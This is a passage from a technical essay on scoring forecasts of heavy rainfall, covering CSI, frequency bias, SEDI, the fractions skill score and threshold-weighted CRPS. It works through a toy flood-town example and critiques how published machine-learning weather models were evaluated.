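The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking of forecasting systems. *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (Lee, Yang and Kim, 2025) compared six systems against radar observations over Korea in the summer of 2024. At 10 mm in six hours, GraphCast performed best and had a frequency bias near 1. At 25 mm it forecast too few events, and at 50 mm it was the worst of the six. Lee and colleagues attribute this decline to training losses that favour smooth fields. Resolution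 probably also contributed, since GraphCast's grid cells are about 25 km across and the comparison used a 2 km grid.

Evaluators can also compute CSI above a local percentile, such as the 95th, instead of a fixed amount. However, a model that is too dry will still exceed the observed percentile too rarely, which lowers its CSI.

A different method, matched percentiles, uses the model's own 95th percentile as the threshold for its forecasts. If a town's 95th percentile is 12 mm in the observations but 8 mm in the model, a 10 mm forecast counts as a warning under this method, but would not if the observed percentile were the threshold. Matching percentiles makes the number of warnings equal the number of events, apart from ties and sampling error, so CSI depends only on whether the model gave its largest amounts on the right days.

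*A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of warning threshold can change which model scores higher. It compared daily rain forecasts for 2020 from FuXi, a machine-learning model, and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, using ERA5 as the truth. Three days ahead, FuXi forecast 50 mm only 16% as often as it occurred, and its CSI was 0.025 lower than ECMWF's. Munim and colleagues then used a separate set of days to choose a threshold for each model that made its warnings as frequent as the events. With these thresholds, FuXi's CSI was 0.082 higher than ECMWF's.

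The two results are useful to different people. Someone who reads FuXi's raw forecast in millimetres gets very few warnings of 50 mm. A weather service that first corrects the rainfall amounts could get more useful forecasts from FuXi than from the physics-based model, if ERA5 represents actual rainfall well enough.

### Turning an ensemble into a yes or no

An ensemble needs a further step, because its members can disagree. In the flood town, where 105 mm falls every tenth day, ensemble A has all ten members at 15 mm, B has nine at 5 mm and one at 105 mm, and C has all ten at 105 mm. At a threshold of 50 mm, the results are:

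| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI of the ensemble mean | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| CSI of each member, averaged | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| CSI from the members' combined counts | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| CSI, warning if at least 10% of members exceed 50 mm | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CSI, warning if at least 30% of members exceed 50 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Frequency bias from the members' combined counts | 0 | 1 | 10 |

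B has the true distribution, yet C, which forecasts a flood every day, beats or ties with it under every method. Only the frequency bias shows that C forecasts floods too often. ETS and the Heidke score remove C's advantage, but they are zero for all three ensembles (for B, from the combined counts) because none of the forecasts changes from day to day, so none helps to identify the flood day. B gets no credit for its correct 10% probability because these scores assess yes/no forecasts, not probabilities.

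Averaging the members' scores gives B a score of 0.01, because nine members never forecast a flood and score 0, while the tenth always does and scores 0.10. In a real ensemble, the wettest member changes from day to day. If B's flood forecast moved randomly among the members, each member would have a CSI of 0.05.

*CSU-PCAST* computes CSI separately for each member and starting time and averages the results, but it computes frequency bias from the combined counts. Scoring members separately treats the ensemble as a set of single forecasts, so each member receives the double penalty for its own misplaced storms, even if the members together give the right probabilities.

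The best probability cut-off for issuing a warning depends on the score. An extra warning with probability q of being correct adds q to the expected hits and 1 − q to the expected false alarms, and removes q from the expected misses. The numerator of CSI rises by q and the denominator by 1 − q, so the warning raises CSI if q is greater than CSI/(1 + CSI). The 30-member ensemble in the Korean radar study reached a CSI of about 0.08 for 40 mm/h. At that level, any warning with a calibrated probability above 7% would raise CSI, but the study used a cut-off of 30%.

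The Peirce skill score is the hit rate, H = a/(a + c), minus the false-alarm rate, F = b/(b + d), where a counts hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct negatives. Over n days with base rate p, one more warning on a day when the event has probability q adds on average q/(np) to H and (1 − q)/(n(1 − p)) to F, so it raises the expected score whenever q exceeds p. For an event that happens on 1% of days, a forecaster maximizes the expected score by warning whenever the chance is above 1%, even though most of those warnings may be false.

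*Self-Adaptive Quantiles for Precipitation Forecasting* (2025) reduces an ensemble to a single amount, the point where the forecast's cumulative distribution crosses the climatological one. This amount exceeds a threshold exactly when the forecast probability of exceeding that threshold is greater than the base rate. If the ensemble is calibrated, predicting an exceedance in exactly those cases gives the best Peirce score, so the same amount can be used at every threshold.

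The paper tested the idea on ECMWF ensemble forecasts of daily rain in France over three summers. The crossing-point amount had the best Peirce score of the methods compared, while the ensemble mean had the best RMSE. The largest ensemble member had the worst RMSE but was the most valuable for users whose protective measures cost very little compared with the damage they prevent. The crossing-point amount forecasts rare events too often because it optimises the Peirce score.

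### Why scores shrink for rarer events

Ferro and Stephenson show the problem using 6,266 six-hour rain totals from Eskdalemuir in Scotland and forecasts from a Met Office model with a 12 km grid. As they raised the threshold, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero. Most scores based on the four counts behave similarly, because hits usually become rare faster than events do.

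For forecasts with no frequency bias, the share of hits, a/n, is assumed to be approximately κp^(1/η) when the event frequency p is small, where κ is a positive constant and η lies between 0 and 1. Random warnings have a/n = p², so their η is 0.5. The hit rate is κp^(1/η − 1), so both it and CSI shrink to zero as p does, unless η is 1. The useful quantity is η, which describes how quickly the share of hits falls as events become rarer.

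Their symmetric extremal dependence index is designed to recover it:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

For a rare event without frequency bias, F is close to p, and the terms in 1 − F and 1 − H become negligible. Substituting the expression for H then gives a limit of 2η − 1. The index is 0 for random forecasts and approaches 1 for perfect ones. At Eskdalemuir it settled near two-thirds, which implies an η of five-sixths. Setting κ to 1 for simplicity gives:

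| Base rate | Hit rate | CSI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

CSI falls by four-fifths across the table, while SEDI barely changes over the last three rows. A low CSI is therefore normal at a high threshold, and is of little use for judging a model without another model's CSI at the same threshold and place.

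### Reading SEDI with frequency bias

Ferro and Stephenson recommend matching the forecast and observed percentiles before computing SEDI, and reporting the original frequency bias separately. ECMWF, which has used SEDI to verify its rain forecasts, also treats forecasting events with the correct frequency as a basic measure of quality. *PARDIG* and the heavy-rain forecasting paper *DPSformer* (2025) report both SEDI and frequency bias but don't describe the matching step.

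Leaving out the frequency bias can hide many false alarms. Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, trained a model to add detail to coarse daily weather data and used SEDI as the main score for extremes. The model's estimate of the 99.9th percentile detected 1,598 of 2,111 cases of at least 200 mm in Florida, while a conventional model detected 88. Their SEDI scores were 0.932 and 0.564, respectively.

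The main results don't include frequency bias, but it can be estimated from the other published figures. The new model's hit rate of 0.757 and SEDI of 0.932 correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.00145, or roughly 17,000 false alarms across the 11.6 million combinations of grid cell and day in the test. The model therefore predicted the event almost nine times as often as it happened, and more than nine in ten of its warnings were wrong. The same calculation gives the conventional model a frequency bias of only about 0.1.

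Some over-forecasting is inevitable, because even a perfect estimate of the 99.9th percentile exceeds 200 mm wherever the chance of exceeding 200 mm is more than 0.1%. That may suit an emergency manager who wants to miss almost no events. But the gain in SEDI combines better detection with much more frequent warnings, and the conventional model might have detected many more events if Najafi and colleagues had lowered its threshold.

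SEDI also becomes unreliable when a count is zero. In California, three of the new model's percentile estimates had no misses among the 15 cases above 300 mm, and the paper lists a SEDI of 1.000 for each. Ferro and Stephenson's formula contains ln(1 − H), which is undefined when there are no misses. As the misses approach zero, this term dominates the numerator and denominator, so SEDI tends to 1 whatever the false-alarm rate. The 1.000 therefore shows only that these estimates missed none of the 15 events.

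The name "SEDI" can refer to different scores. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses it for the share of observed extremes, high and low, that the model also placed in the extreme range. This hit rate does not penalize false alarms, so its values are not comparable with those of Ferro and Stephenson's SEDI.

### Allowing for small displacements

All these scores impose the double penalty even when a storm is only one grid cell out of place. Pooled CSI reduces this penalty by dividing the map into blocks, replacing the values in each block with their maximum or average, and then applying the threshold. With maximum pooling, a forecast gets a hit if it has heavy rain anywhere in a block where heavy rain fell. The score therefore doesn't penalize a displacement within a block, but it still penalizes a shorter one that crosses a block boundary.

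Maximum pooling can magnify frequency bias. A sharp radar image has scattered peaks, each of which can push a whole block above the threshold, while a smooth forecast of the same storm stays just below it. Munim and colleagues measured this with SEVIR, a radar dataset of storms used to test short-range forecasts. At the highest threshold commonly used with SEVIR, 0.081% of pixels count as events. One model's frequency bias was 0.29 without pooling and 0.17 with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

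That model was the first stage of CasCast, which adds a diffusion model as a second stage to sharpen the forecast. CasCast's developers reported that the second stage raised pooled CSI by 92% at this threshold, and they presented this as evidence of better forecasts of regional extremes. Munim and colleagues reran both stages, then used separate storms to correct the rain amounts each one forecast. The correction kept the pixels in the same order from driest to wettest, so it could not move a storm.

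| | First stage alone | With diffusion stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled frequency bias | 0.172 | 1.037 |
| Pooled CSI | 0.147 | 0.307 |
| Pooled CSI after correction | 0.264 | 0.298 |

The correction removed 88% of the relative gain. Two other versions of the correction removed slightly more than all of the gain, leaving the diffusion stage slightly behind the first stage. The uncorrected figures imply that an event occurred in about 87% of the blocks where the first stage forecast one, compared with 46% with the diffusion stage. The first stage had a low CSI because it rarely forecast the event, not because it put the event in the wrong place.

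Munim and colleagues accept that predicting the right intensity is a real skill, but they object to treating the higher CSI as evidence of better placement. The result also depends on the pooling method. With average pooling, the diffusion stage was slightly behind even before any correction. The correction reversed the order in 64 of 450 comparisons among six systems. These comparisons overlap heavily, so they show that such reversals happen but don't measure how common they are in published work.

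The fractions skill score (FSS) uses overlapping neighbourhoods instead of fixed blocks. Let f be the share of cells above the threshold in a window around a grid cell in the forecast, and g the same share in the observations. Then

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f² + g²),

summed over all windows. In the earlier two-cell example, 50 mm fell on one cell and the forecaster put it in the other. At a threshold of 40 mm, windows of one cell give an FSS of 0, while a window covering both cells has f = g = 0.5 and an FSS of 1. The smooth forecast of 25 mm in both cells, which had the lowest squared error, never reaches the threshold and gets 0 with either window.

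The FSS still depends on the frequency bias, B. When the window covers the whole map, the FSS reduces to 2B/(1 + B²), so a model that forecasts heavy rain at half as many grid points as observed scores 0.8 at that scale.

Over-forecasting can also raise the FSS. *CSU-PCAST* examined one storm, Typhoon Sanba, over South China in October 2023, with a threshold of 50 mm in 72 hours. The new model's ensemble members had an average FSS of 0.560, compared with 0.481 for GEFS. But the observed rain exceeded the threshold in 53% of the region, so a forecast that every cell would exceed it would have had an FSS of about 0.69 or more, depending on the window. The new model placed the rain better than GEFS, with a spatial correlation of 0.47 against 0.07, but its regional total was 66% too low, compared with 53% for GEFS.

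### Comparing percentiles over a season

Evaluators can also ignore dates and compare the distributions of forecast and observed amounts over a whole season or year. A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows each percentile of the forecasts against the same percentile of the observations. A point below the diagonal means that the forecast amount is too small at that percentile. The relative quantile error is (forecast percentile − observed percentile)/observed percentile.

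In the flood town, the observed 95th percentile is 105 mm. With all members and days combined, A's 95th percentile is 15 mm, a relative error of −86%, while B's distribution matches the observations at every percentile. This comparison separates A from B, which RMSE could not do. But C's 95th percentile is also 105 mm, so it has no error there, although its median is 105 mm instead of 5 mm. A forecast that predicts too much rain every day can thus pass a test restricted to high percentiles.

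The comparison is most useful for finding the cause of a poor score. *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) found that one model had a low CSI for rain above 0.1 mm. The lower part of its distribution was too wet, so the cause was systematic drizzle rather than misplaced rain. Every model tested also underestimated the extremes. The machine-learning models did so more than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, and their extremes weakened further at longer lead times.

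In *CSU-PCAST*, the new model and GEFS both underestimated the highest percentiles over 2023, but the new model came closer to the observations. Its maps were smoother, though, with an average rain gradient 39% of the observed value, compared with 60% for GEFS. A Q-Q plot can't show this smoothness because it leaves out where and when the rain fell.

Shuffling the dates in a perfect set of forecasts would leave the plot unchanged. Climate modellers rely on this property because the individual days in a climate simulation don't correspond to real dates. *Generating realistic global precipitation fields from modelled atmospheric circulation* (2025) produced rain maps from such a simulation, and they closely matched ERA5 in annual rainfall on days above the 95th percentile. That is the right test for a climate simulation, but a weather forecast also has to get the day right. In the French study,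 ECMWF's unperturbed run was the only single-value forecast whose distribution still resembled the observed one five days ahead, yet it missed several large rain events around Toulouse.

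## Probability scores that give weight to heavy rain

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares each day's whole forecast distribution with the rain that fell that day. It therefore keeps the forecast probabilities, which yes/no scores discard, and the dates, which are lost when percentiles are compared over a season. Weighted versions of the CRPS give more weight to heavy rain.

### Three forms of the CRPS

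The CRPS is the Brier score added up over all rain thresholds. Let F(z) be the forecast probability of at most z mm, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the observed amount y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The integral runs over millimetres, so the score is also in millimetres.

The same number can be computed from percentiles. The quantile score of a forecast amount q, for a level α between 0 and 1, is

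QS(q, y) = α(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y < q.

At α = 0.95, the quantile score penalises forecasting a millimetre too little 19 times as much as forecasting a millimetre too much. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting their 95th percentile. The CRPS is twice the integral of the forecast's quantile scores over α from 0 to 1.

The third form uses distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

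where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, this becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second rewards spread among the members. Without it, a forecaster would score best by putting every member at the median. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

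In the flood town, ensemble A has all ten members at 15 mm and C has all ten at 105 mm. B matches the true distribution, with nine members at 5 mm and one at 105 mm. Two random draws from B differ by 100 mm with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and are otherwise equal, so their average difference is 18 mm. Half of that, 9 mm, is the credit for spread, which is subtracted from the members' average distance from the observation. On a 5 mm day, that distance is 10 mm and the score is 1 mm. On a flood day, the distance is 90 mm and the score is 81 mm. B's average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9 mm.

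A and C have no spread, so their CRPS is their mean absolute error. A is off by 10 mm on ordinary days and 90 mm on flood days, which averages 18 mm. C is off by 100 mm on ordinary days and exactly right on flood days, which averages 90 mm. The CRPS therefore ranks B first, whereas A and B tied on the RMSE of the ensemble mean.

### The fair version for small ensembles

A small random sample gets a worse CRPS, on average, than the distribution it came from. The double sum pairs each member with itself, at a distance of zero, and so underestimates the average distance between two independent draws. This raises the expected score by E|X − X′|/(2M). In the flood town, the expected CRPS of a random sample from the true distribution would be 13.5 mm with two members, 9.9 mm with ten and 9.18 mm with 50, compared with 9 mm for the distribution itself.

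The fair CRPS, which Ferro proposed in 2013, removes this excess by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². The correction matters most when training a model on two or four members at a time, as Lang and colleagues did, because minimizing the uncorrected score would give the model too little spread.

The fair version suits only members that behave like random draws. B's members match the true distribution exactly, so they have no sampling error to remove. But the fair formula still raises B's credit for spread from 9 to 10 mm and lowers its average score to 8 mm, which is better than the true distribution can achieve. When Loveday and Hertneky used the grid cells around a rain gauge as members, they kept the uncorrected formula because they treated those cells as the complete forecast. They caution that neighbouring cells depend on each other.

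### Why light rain dominates the average

The Brier score is small at thresholds that rain rarely exceeds. A forecaster who always issues the long-run frequency p gets an average Brier score of p(1 − p). If 30% of days bring more than 1 mm and 0.1% bring more than 80 mm, this score is 0.21 at 1 mm and 0.001 at 80 mm. In the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, a millimetre near 1 mm then contributes about 200 times as much as a millimetre near 80 mm.

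Loveday and Hertneky found that low thresholds contributed much of the average CRPS for six-hour rain forecasts in the United States. They therefore plotted the Brier scores for thresholds above 30 mm separately, on a logarithmic axis.

Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026), in *RainFlow*, give figures that show the size of the effect. Their model estimates the current rain rate over France from infrared satellite images, which show cloud tops and not the rain beneath them. It generates 50 possible rain maps for each image. They compared these with a conventional model's single smooth estimate, using radar as the truth for 1,349 scenes from 2019:

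| Thresholds included | Single estimate, mm/h | 50-member ensemble, mm/h | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary CRPS) | 0.408 | 0.275 | 32.6% |
| Above 10 mm/h | 0.0332 | 0.0301 | 9.4% |
| Above 50 mm/h | 0.0034 | 0.0033 | 3.5% |

Thresholds above 10 mm/h make up 11% of the ensemble's CRPS, and those above 50 mm/h about 1%. Almost 98% of the improvement in CRPS came from thresholds below 10 mm/h. The test set deliberately includes extra scenes with heavy rain, so heavy rain would contribute even less in an ordinary sample.

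The ensemble's advantage also comes from expressing uncertainty, not from more accurate individual maps. A single member had an average absolute error of 0.520 mm/h, compared with 0.408 mm/h for the conventional estimate.

The gain above 50 mm/h was small even though the generated maps contained very heavy rain about as often as the radar did, up to about 300 mm/h, while the conventional estimates stopped near 100 mm/h. Producing heavy rain with the right frequency improves the score only modestly if its position remains uncertain, and cloud tops give little information about exactly where the heaviest rain is falling. Even at 10 mm/h, the ensemble's probabilities reached the usual standard of useful skill only in neighbourhoods about 60 km across.

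### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighting the thresholds inside the integral. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the weight w(z) is never negative. The most common choice is a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, which leaves only the part of the integral above t.

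This version equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every member and the observation with the larger of itself and t. To see why, consider the two ranges separately:

- Below t, there are no values left after the replacement. The forecast's cumulative distribution and the observation's step function are both zero, so their difference adds nothing.
- At any z above t, the share of members at or below z is the same as before, because the replacement only moved members from below t up to t. The same holds for the observation, so this part of the integral does not change.

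The distance formula therefore still applies, with xᵢ and y replaced by max(xᵢ, t) and max(y, t). *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for forecast distributions in general. Other weights need a different transformation v, whose slope at each amount is the weight w at that amount. This transformation doubles the length of a range with a weight of 2 and shrinks a range with no weight to a point.

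With t = 50 mm in the flood town, the transformed observation is 50 mm on ordinary days and 105 mm on flood days. The calculation for each ensemble is:

- A becomes ten members at 50 mm. It scores 0 on ordinary days and 55 on flood days, so its average is 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 mm.
- B becomes nine members at 50 mm and one at 105 mm, with a credit for spread of 0.9 × 0.1 × 55 = 4.95. It scores 5.5 − 4.95 = 0.55 on ordinary days and 49.5 − 4.95 = 44.55 on flood days, so its average is 4.95 mm.
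- C stays at 105 mm. It scores 55 on ordinary days and 0 on flood days, so its average is 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 mm.

The twCRPS is proper because the Brier score is proper at every threshold. A forecaster who reports honest probabilities minimizes the expected Brier score at each threshold, and therefore any sum of those scores with weights fixed in advance. The weights depend on the threshold and not on the observed rainfall, so days without heavy rain still count toward the score. C's entire penalty comes from those days, so an evaluator who scored only the flood days would give C a perfect score. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma.

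However, the twCRPS is not strictly proper, because its weight is zero below t and only the total probability there affects the score. For example, the score is 5.5 whether ten members are at 5 mm, 15 mm or 49 mm.

### Why the tail scores barely separate A from B

| Score (lower is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 18 | 9 | 90 |
| twCRPS above 50 mm | 5.5 | 4.95 | 49.5 |
| Brier score at 50 mm | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
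| Quantile score, 95th percentile | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Forecast A gives a flood no chance and forecast B gives it the correct 10%, yet A's twCRPS is only 11% higher. The twCRPS here equals the Brier score at 50 mm multiplied by 55, because no ensemble member or observation lies between 50 and 105 mm. Even B's correct probability has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because nobody can know which day will bring the flood. A's forecast of zero adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to that.

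The CRPS seems to separate A and B much better, but mostly for a reason unrelated to floods. Thresholds between 5 and 15 mm, where A gives a 100% chance of exceedance and the true chance is 10%, account for 8.1 of the 9 mm by which A's CRPS exceeds B's. An ensemble with all ten members at 5 mm would have a CRPS of 10 mm, only 11% above B's, while still giving no chance of a flood.

Small differences make the ranking unreliable in short tests. A's twCRPS is 0.55 mm better than B's on each ordinary day, because B is penalized for its 10% flood probability, but 10.45 mm worse on each flood day. B therefore scores better overall only if floods occur on more than 5% of the test days. In a 30-day test, A would win if there were at most one flood day, which has a probability of about 18% if the days are independent.

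Lerch and colleagues point out that if no observation exceeds the threshold, the twCRPS depends only on the forecasts, and the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. They simulated samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts, one with too light a tail. As they raised the threshold, the twCRPS stopped identifying the better forecast and increasingly favoured the light-tailed one. It did better when the true distribution had a light tail, but possibly only because it favours light tails when data are scarce. They conclude that weighted scores generally add little statistical power.

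### Weighting percentiles instead of amounts

The 95th-percentile score has the opposite weakness. It separates A from B clearly but gives B and C the same score, because both have the correct 95th percentile and C's error is in its lower percentiles.

Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed a quantile-weighted CRPS, which weights the quantile score at each level α and sums the results. Putting weight only on levels above 0.9 does not solve the problem, because A scores 1.8 while B and C both score 0.9. A weight of α² emphasizes high percentiles without ignoring the rest. The scores are then 6.0 for A, 4.1 for B and 15 for C, which is a sensible order.

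Threshold weights emphasize chosen rainfall amounts, while percentile weights emphasize the upper part of each day's forecast, however little rain that involves. On a day when the forecast's 95th percentile is 2 mm, the 95th-percentile score evaluates that 2 mm value, but the twCRPS above 50 mm is zero or close to it unless more than 50 mm falls. The quantile score therefore suits an engineer who needs an amount with a fixed 5% risk of being too low, whereas a forecaster who has to warn of 50 mm needs a threshold-based score.

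### The censored log score

The censored likelihood score, or censored log score, applies the logarithmic score to heavy rain. Lerch and colleagues give its general form, with a weight w between 0 and 1 and a forecast density f:

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z) f(z) dz).

With a weight of 1 above t and 0 below, the score is −log f(y) when the observation exceeds t. Otherwise it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of staying below t. The second term keeps the score proper because, on days without heavy rain, it penalizes a forecaster who exaggerated the risk.

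In the flood town, treating the shares of members as probabilities gives B a score of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 on ordinary days and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 on flood days, an average of 0.33. A and C both have infinite averages, because A gave no chance to a flood that happened and C gave no chance to ordinary days. The score separates B from both, but it suits raw ensembles as poorly as the ordinary log score does. For real rain amounts, the score also requires a density, so the evaluator must first fit a smooth curve to the members, and the result depends on that curve.

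Lerch and colleagues compare it with the conditional likelihood score, which divides f(y) by the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold and ignores days when the observed amount does not exceed it. This score tests only how the forecast distributes probability among amounts above the threshold. B and C both put all their probability above 50 mm at 105 mm, so they tie, although C gives a flood ten times the probability that B does.

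*Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* places the censored log score and the twCRPS in one family. Both move all values outside the range of interest to a single point and then apply an ordinary proper score. They therefore still account for the forecast probability of falling within the range, which the conditional score ignores.

### A weighted squared error for single forecasts

Some services forecast only a single rainfall amount, usually the mean. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* gives a threshold-weighted squared error for this case. The score follows the general form for scores that reward forecasting the mean, with the convex function φ(u) set to (u − a)² above a threshold a and to zero below it. If the forecast x and the observation y are both above a, the score is the usual squared error. If both are below a, it is zero. If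 only the observation exceeds a, it is (y − a)².

The paper demonstrates the score with 10,000 simulated cases. One forecasting system had small errors below a value of 10 and larger errors above it, while the other's errors were the same size throughout. Their ordinary mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, did not differ significantly. Above 10, the second system was clearly better, with a weighted error of 1.36 against 3.53. Below 10, the first system was clearly better, with 0.61 against 2.65.

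The means of A and B still tie under this score. With a = 50 mm, both score 0.1 × 55² = 302.5. C scores 7,975 on every ordinary day and 0 on flood days, an average of 7,177.5.

### How weights express a user's priorities

The idea of choosing the weight to suit the problem is older than the twCRPS. *Weighted scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, quotes an early suggestion that an experimenter might give more weight to values of particular interest.

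*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* gives this an economic meaning. Each threshold represents a user who acts when the forecast exceeds it, such as a council that closes a road at 50 mm. The user's regret is the loss from acting on the forecast instead of on perfect information. The total score is the regret averaged over all thresholds, with the weight determining how much each threshold counts. If the weight is 1 above 50 mm and 0 below, decisions at 60 mm and 200 mm count equally and a decision at 49 mm doesn't count.

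The threshold can strongly affect how much two forecasts' scores differ. Lowering it from 50 to 10 mm in the flood town raises the twCRPS to 13.5 mm for A and 8.55 mm for B, so A's score is 58% higher than B's instead of 11% higher. The gap grows because of A's error between 10 and 15 mm, which gives a flood forecaster no new information.

A gradual weight avoids a sudden jump at a threshold. For daily rain in Sydney, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* uses a weight that is zero up to 35.8 mm, then rises steadily to 1 at 42.2 mm. On average, rain exceeds the lower amount 12 times a year and the higher amount six times. Over two years, one of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's two forecasting systems was better for heavy rain when the forecast was a 90th percentile one or two days ahead, and marginally better for whole distributions, but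 worse for the 25th percentile one day ahead. The better system for heavy rain therefore depended on which part of the distribution a user needed. Two years would normally contain only about 24 days with more than 35.8 mm, so small differences may be due to chance.

In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster knew the true distribution on each occasion and another always issued the long-run distribution. With a sharp cutoff at the 95th percentile, the two forecasters' twCRPS values were 0.018 and 0.019. With a weight that rose smoothly around the same percentile, the values were 0.053 and 0.062. The smooth weight separated the forecasters better, but it also included many ordinary outcomes, so part of the difference did not come from extremes.

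When thresholds are local percentiles, every station contributes to the average twCRPS, but not equally. The score is still in millimetres, so stations where heavy rain far exceeds the local threshold can dominate the average.

### Training on a weighted score

A developer can also fit a model by minimizing a weighted score. The two main experiments of this approach used wind speed. Rain has many exact zeros and usually a longer tail, so the gains and losses may differ in size.

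Wessel and colleagues corrected 48-hour forecasts from the Met Office's 18-member ensemble at 124 British stations. Their model turned the ensemble's mean and spread, together with the season, into a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero. They fitted one version with the CRPS and another with the twCRPS, then tested both on 15 later months.

Training on the twCRPS improved the tail score by about 0.8% on average with a threshold at each station's 80th percentile, and by about 1.3% at the 90th. But it made the ordinary CRPS worse, by 3.64% with the 90th-percentile threshold. In absolute terms, this loss across all wind speeds was much larger than the gain for strong winds. The groups of stations with the largest gains in the tail also tended to have the largest losses overall. The forecast probabilities for very strong winds became noticeably better calibrated, even where the score hardly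 changed.

This trade-off arises because the model is too simple to fit the whole distribution. If it could represent the true distribution, the same forecast would be best under both scores. A bell-shaped curve has only a centre and a width, and the centre and width that best fit strong winds can be wrong for ordinary ones. A twCRPS loss hardly penalizes a poor fit to ordinary winds, just as it gives the same score to ten members at 5 mm and ten at 49 mm.

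Wessel and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data that combined a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one. The CRPS accurately identified the centre of the normal part but not the parameter that controls the tail, while the twCRPS accurately identified the tail parameter but not the centre.

Two methods reduced the loss in CRPS. The first was to train on the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS, which gives thresholds in the tail a weight of 21 and all others a weight of 1. This kept nearly all of the gain in the tail and reduced the loss in CRPS from 3.64% to 1.58%. The second was to train two models separately and average their distributions. With 60% of the weight on the CRPS-trained model, the average kept most of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the loss in CRPS. A weather service can change these weights later without retraining either model.

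Training on the tail also requires more data. Models fitted to a single station showed little or no improvement in twCRPS, and at higher thresholds, more stations were needed for consistent gains. This could be a serious obstacle for extreme rain, since a threshold at the 99.9th percentile leaves far fewer cases than one at the 90th.

Weighting each case by its outcome is a different method, and it can make forecasts worse overall. Wessel and colleagues adapted a loss proposed by others for heavy rain, multiplying the CRPS by a factor that was larger when the observed wind was strong. On cases with extreme wind, the resulting model had a 26% better CRPS than the model trained normally. But over all cases, its Brier score for exceeding the extreme threshold was 18% worse, because it forecast extremes far too often. More data would not fix this, however much was available, because the best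 forecast under such a loss is proportional to w(y)g(y), where w(y) is the weight and g(y) is the true distribution.

A more flexible model can largely avoid the trade-off between accuracy for extremes and accuracy for moderate values. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) compared linear models with neural networks on winter wind forecasts for the Netherlands. Training a linear model only on thresholds above 12 m/s improved its Brier scores by up to about 20% at the highest speeds but made them about 50% worse at some moderate speeds. The best neural networks gained some accuracy above 12 m/s with almost no loss below it. The results above 15 m/s were very uncertain for all models because there were few cases.

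The neural networks needed only a mild weight, which rose from about 1.2 in calm conditions to 1.9 in the strongest winds. One weight that Hakvoort and colleagues selected for the linear models rose about fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1.02. When they trained a linear model with the mild weight instead, its forecasts barely changed. The best weight for training therefore depends on both the model and the user's priorities. A fair comparison of models, however, requires the same weight for all of them.

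## What a single average score cannot show about the tail

Giving heavy rain more weight makes a score more sensitive to the tail, but no weighting lets it reliably detect every wrong tail. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can still get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

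### How a wrong tail can go unnoticed

Suppose the chance of more than z mm of rain in a day is e^(−z/10), which gives a mean of 10 mm. A forecaster issues a mixture, with 99% of the weight on this true distribution and 1% on a heavier-tailed one with the same mean, for which the chance is (1 + z/10)⁻². The mixture is almost right at 50 mm and absurdly wrong at 200 mm:

| Threshold | True frequency | Forecast frequency |
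|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | once in 148 days | once in 144 days |
| 100 mm | once in 60 years | once in 21 years |
| 200 mm | once in 1.3 million years | once in 121 years |

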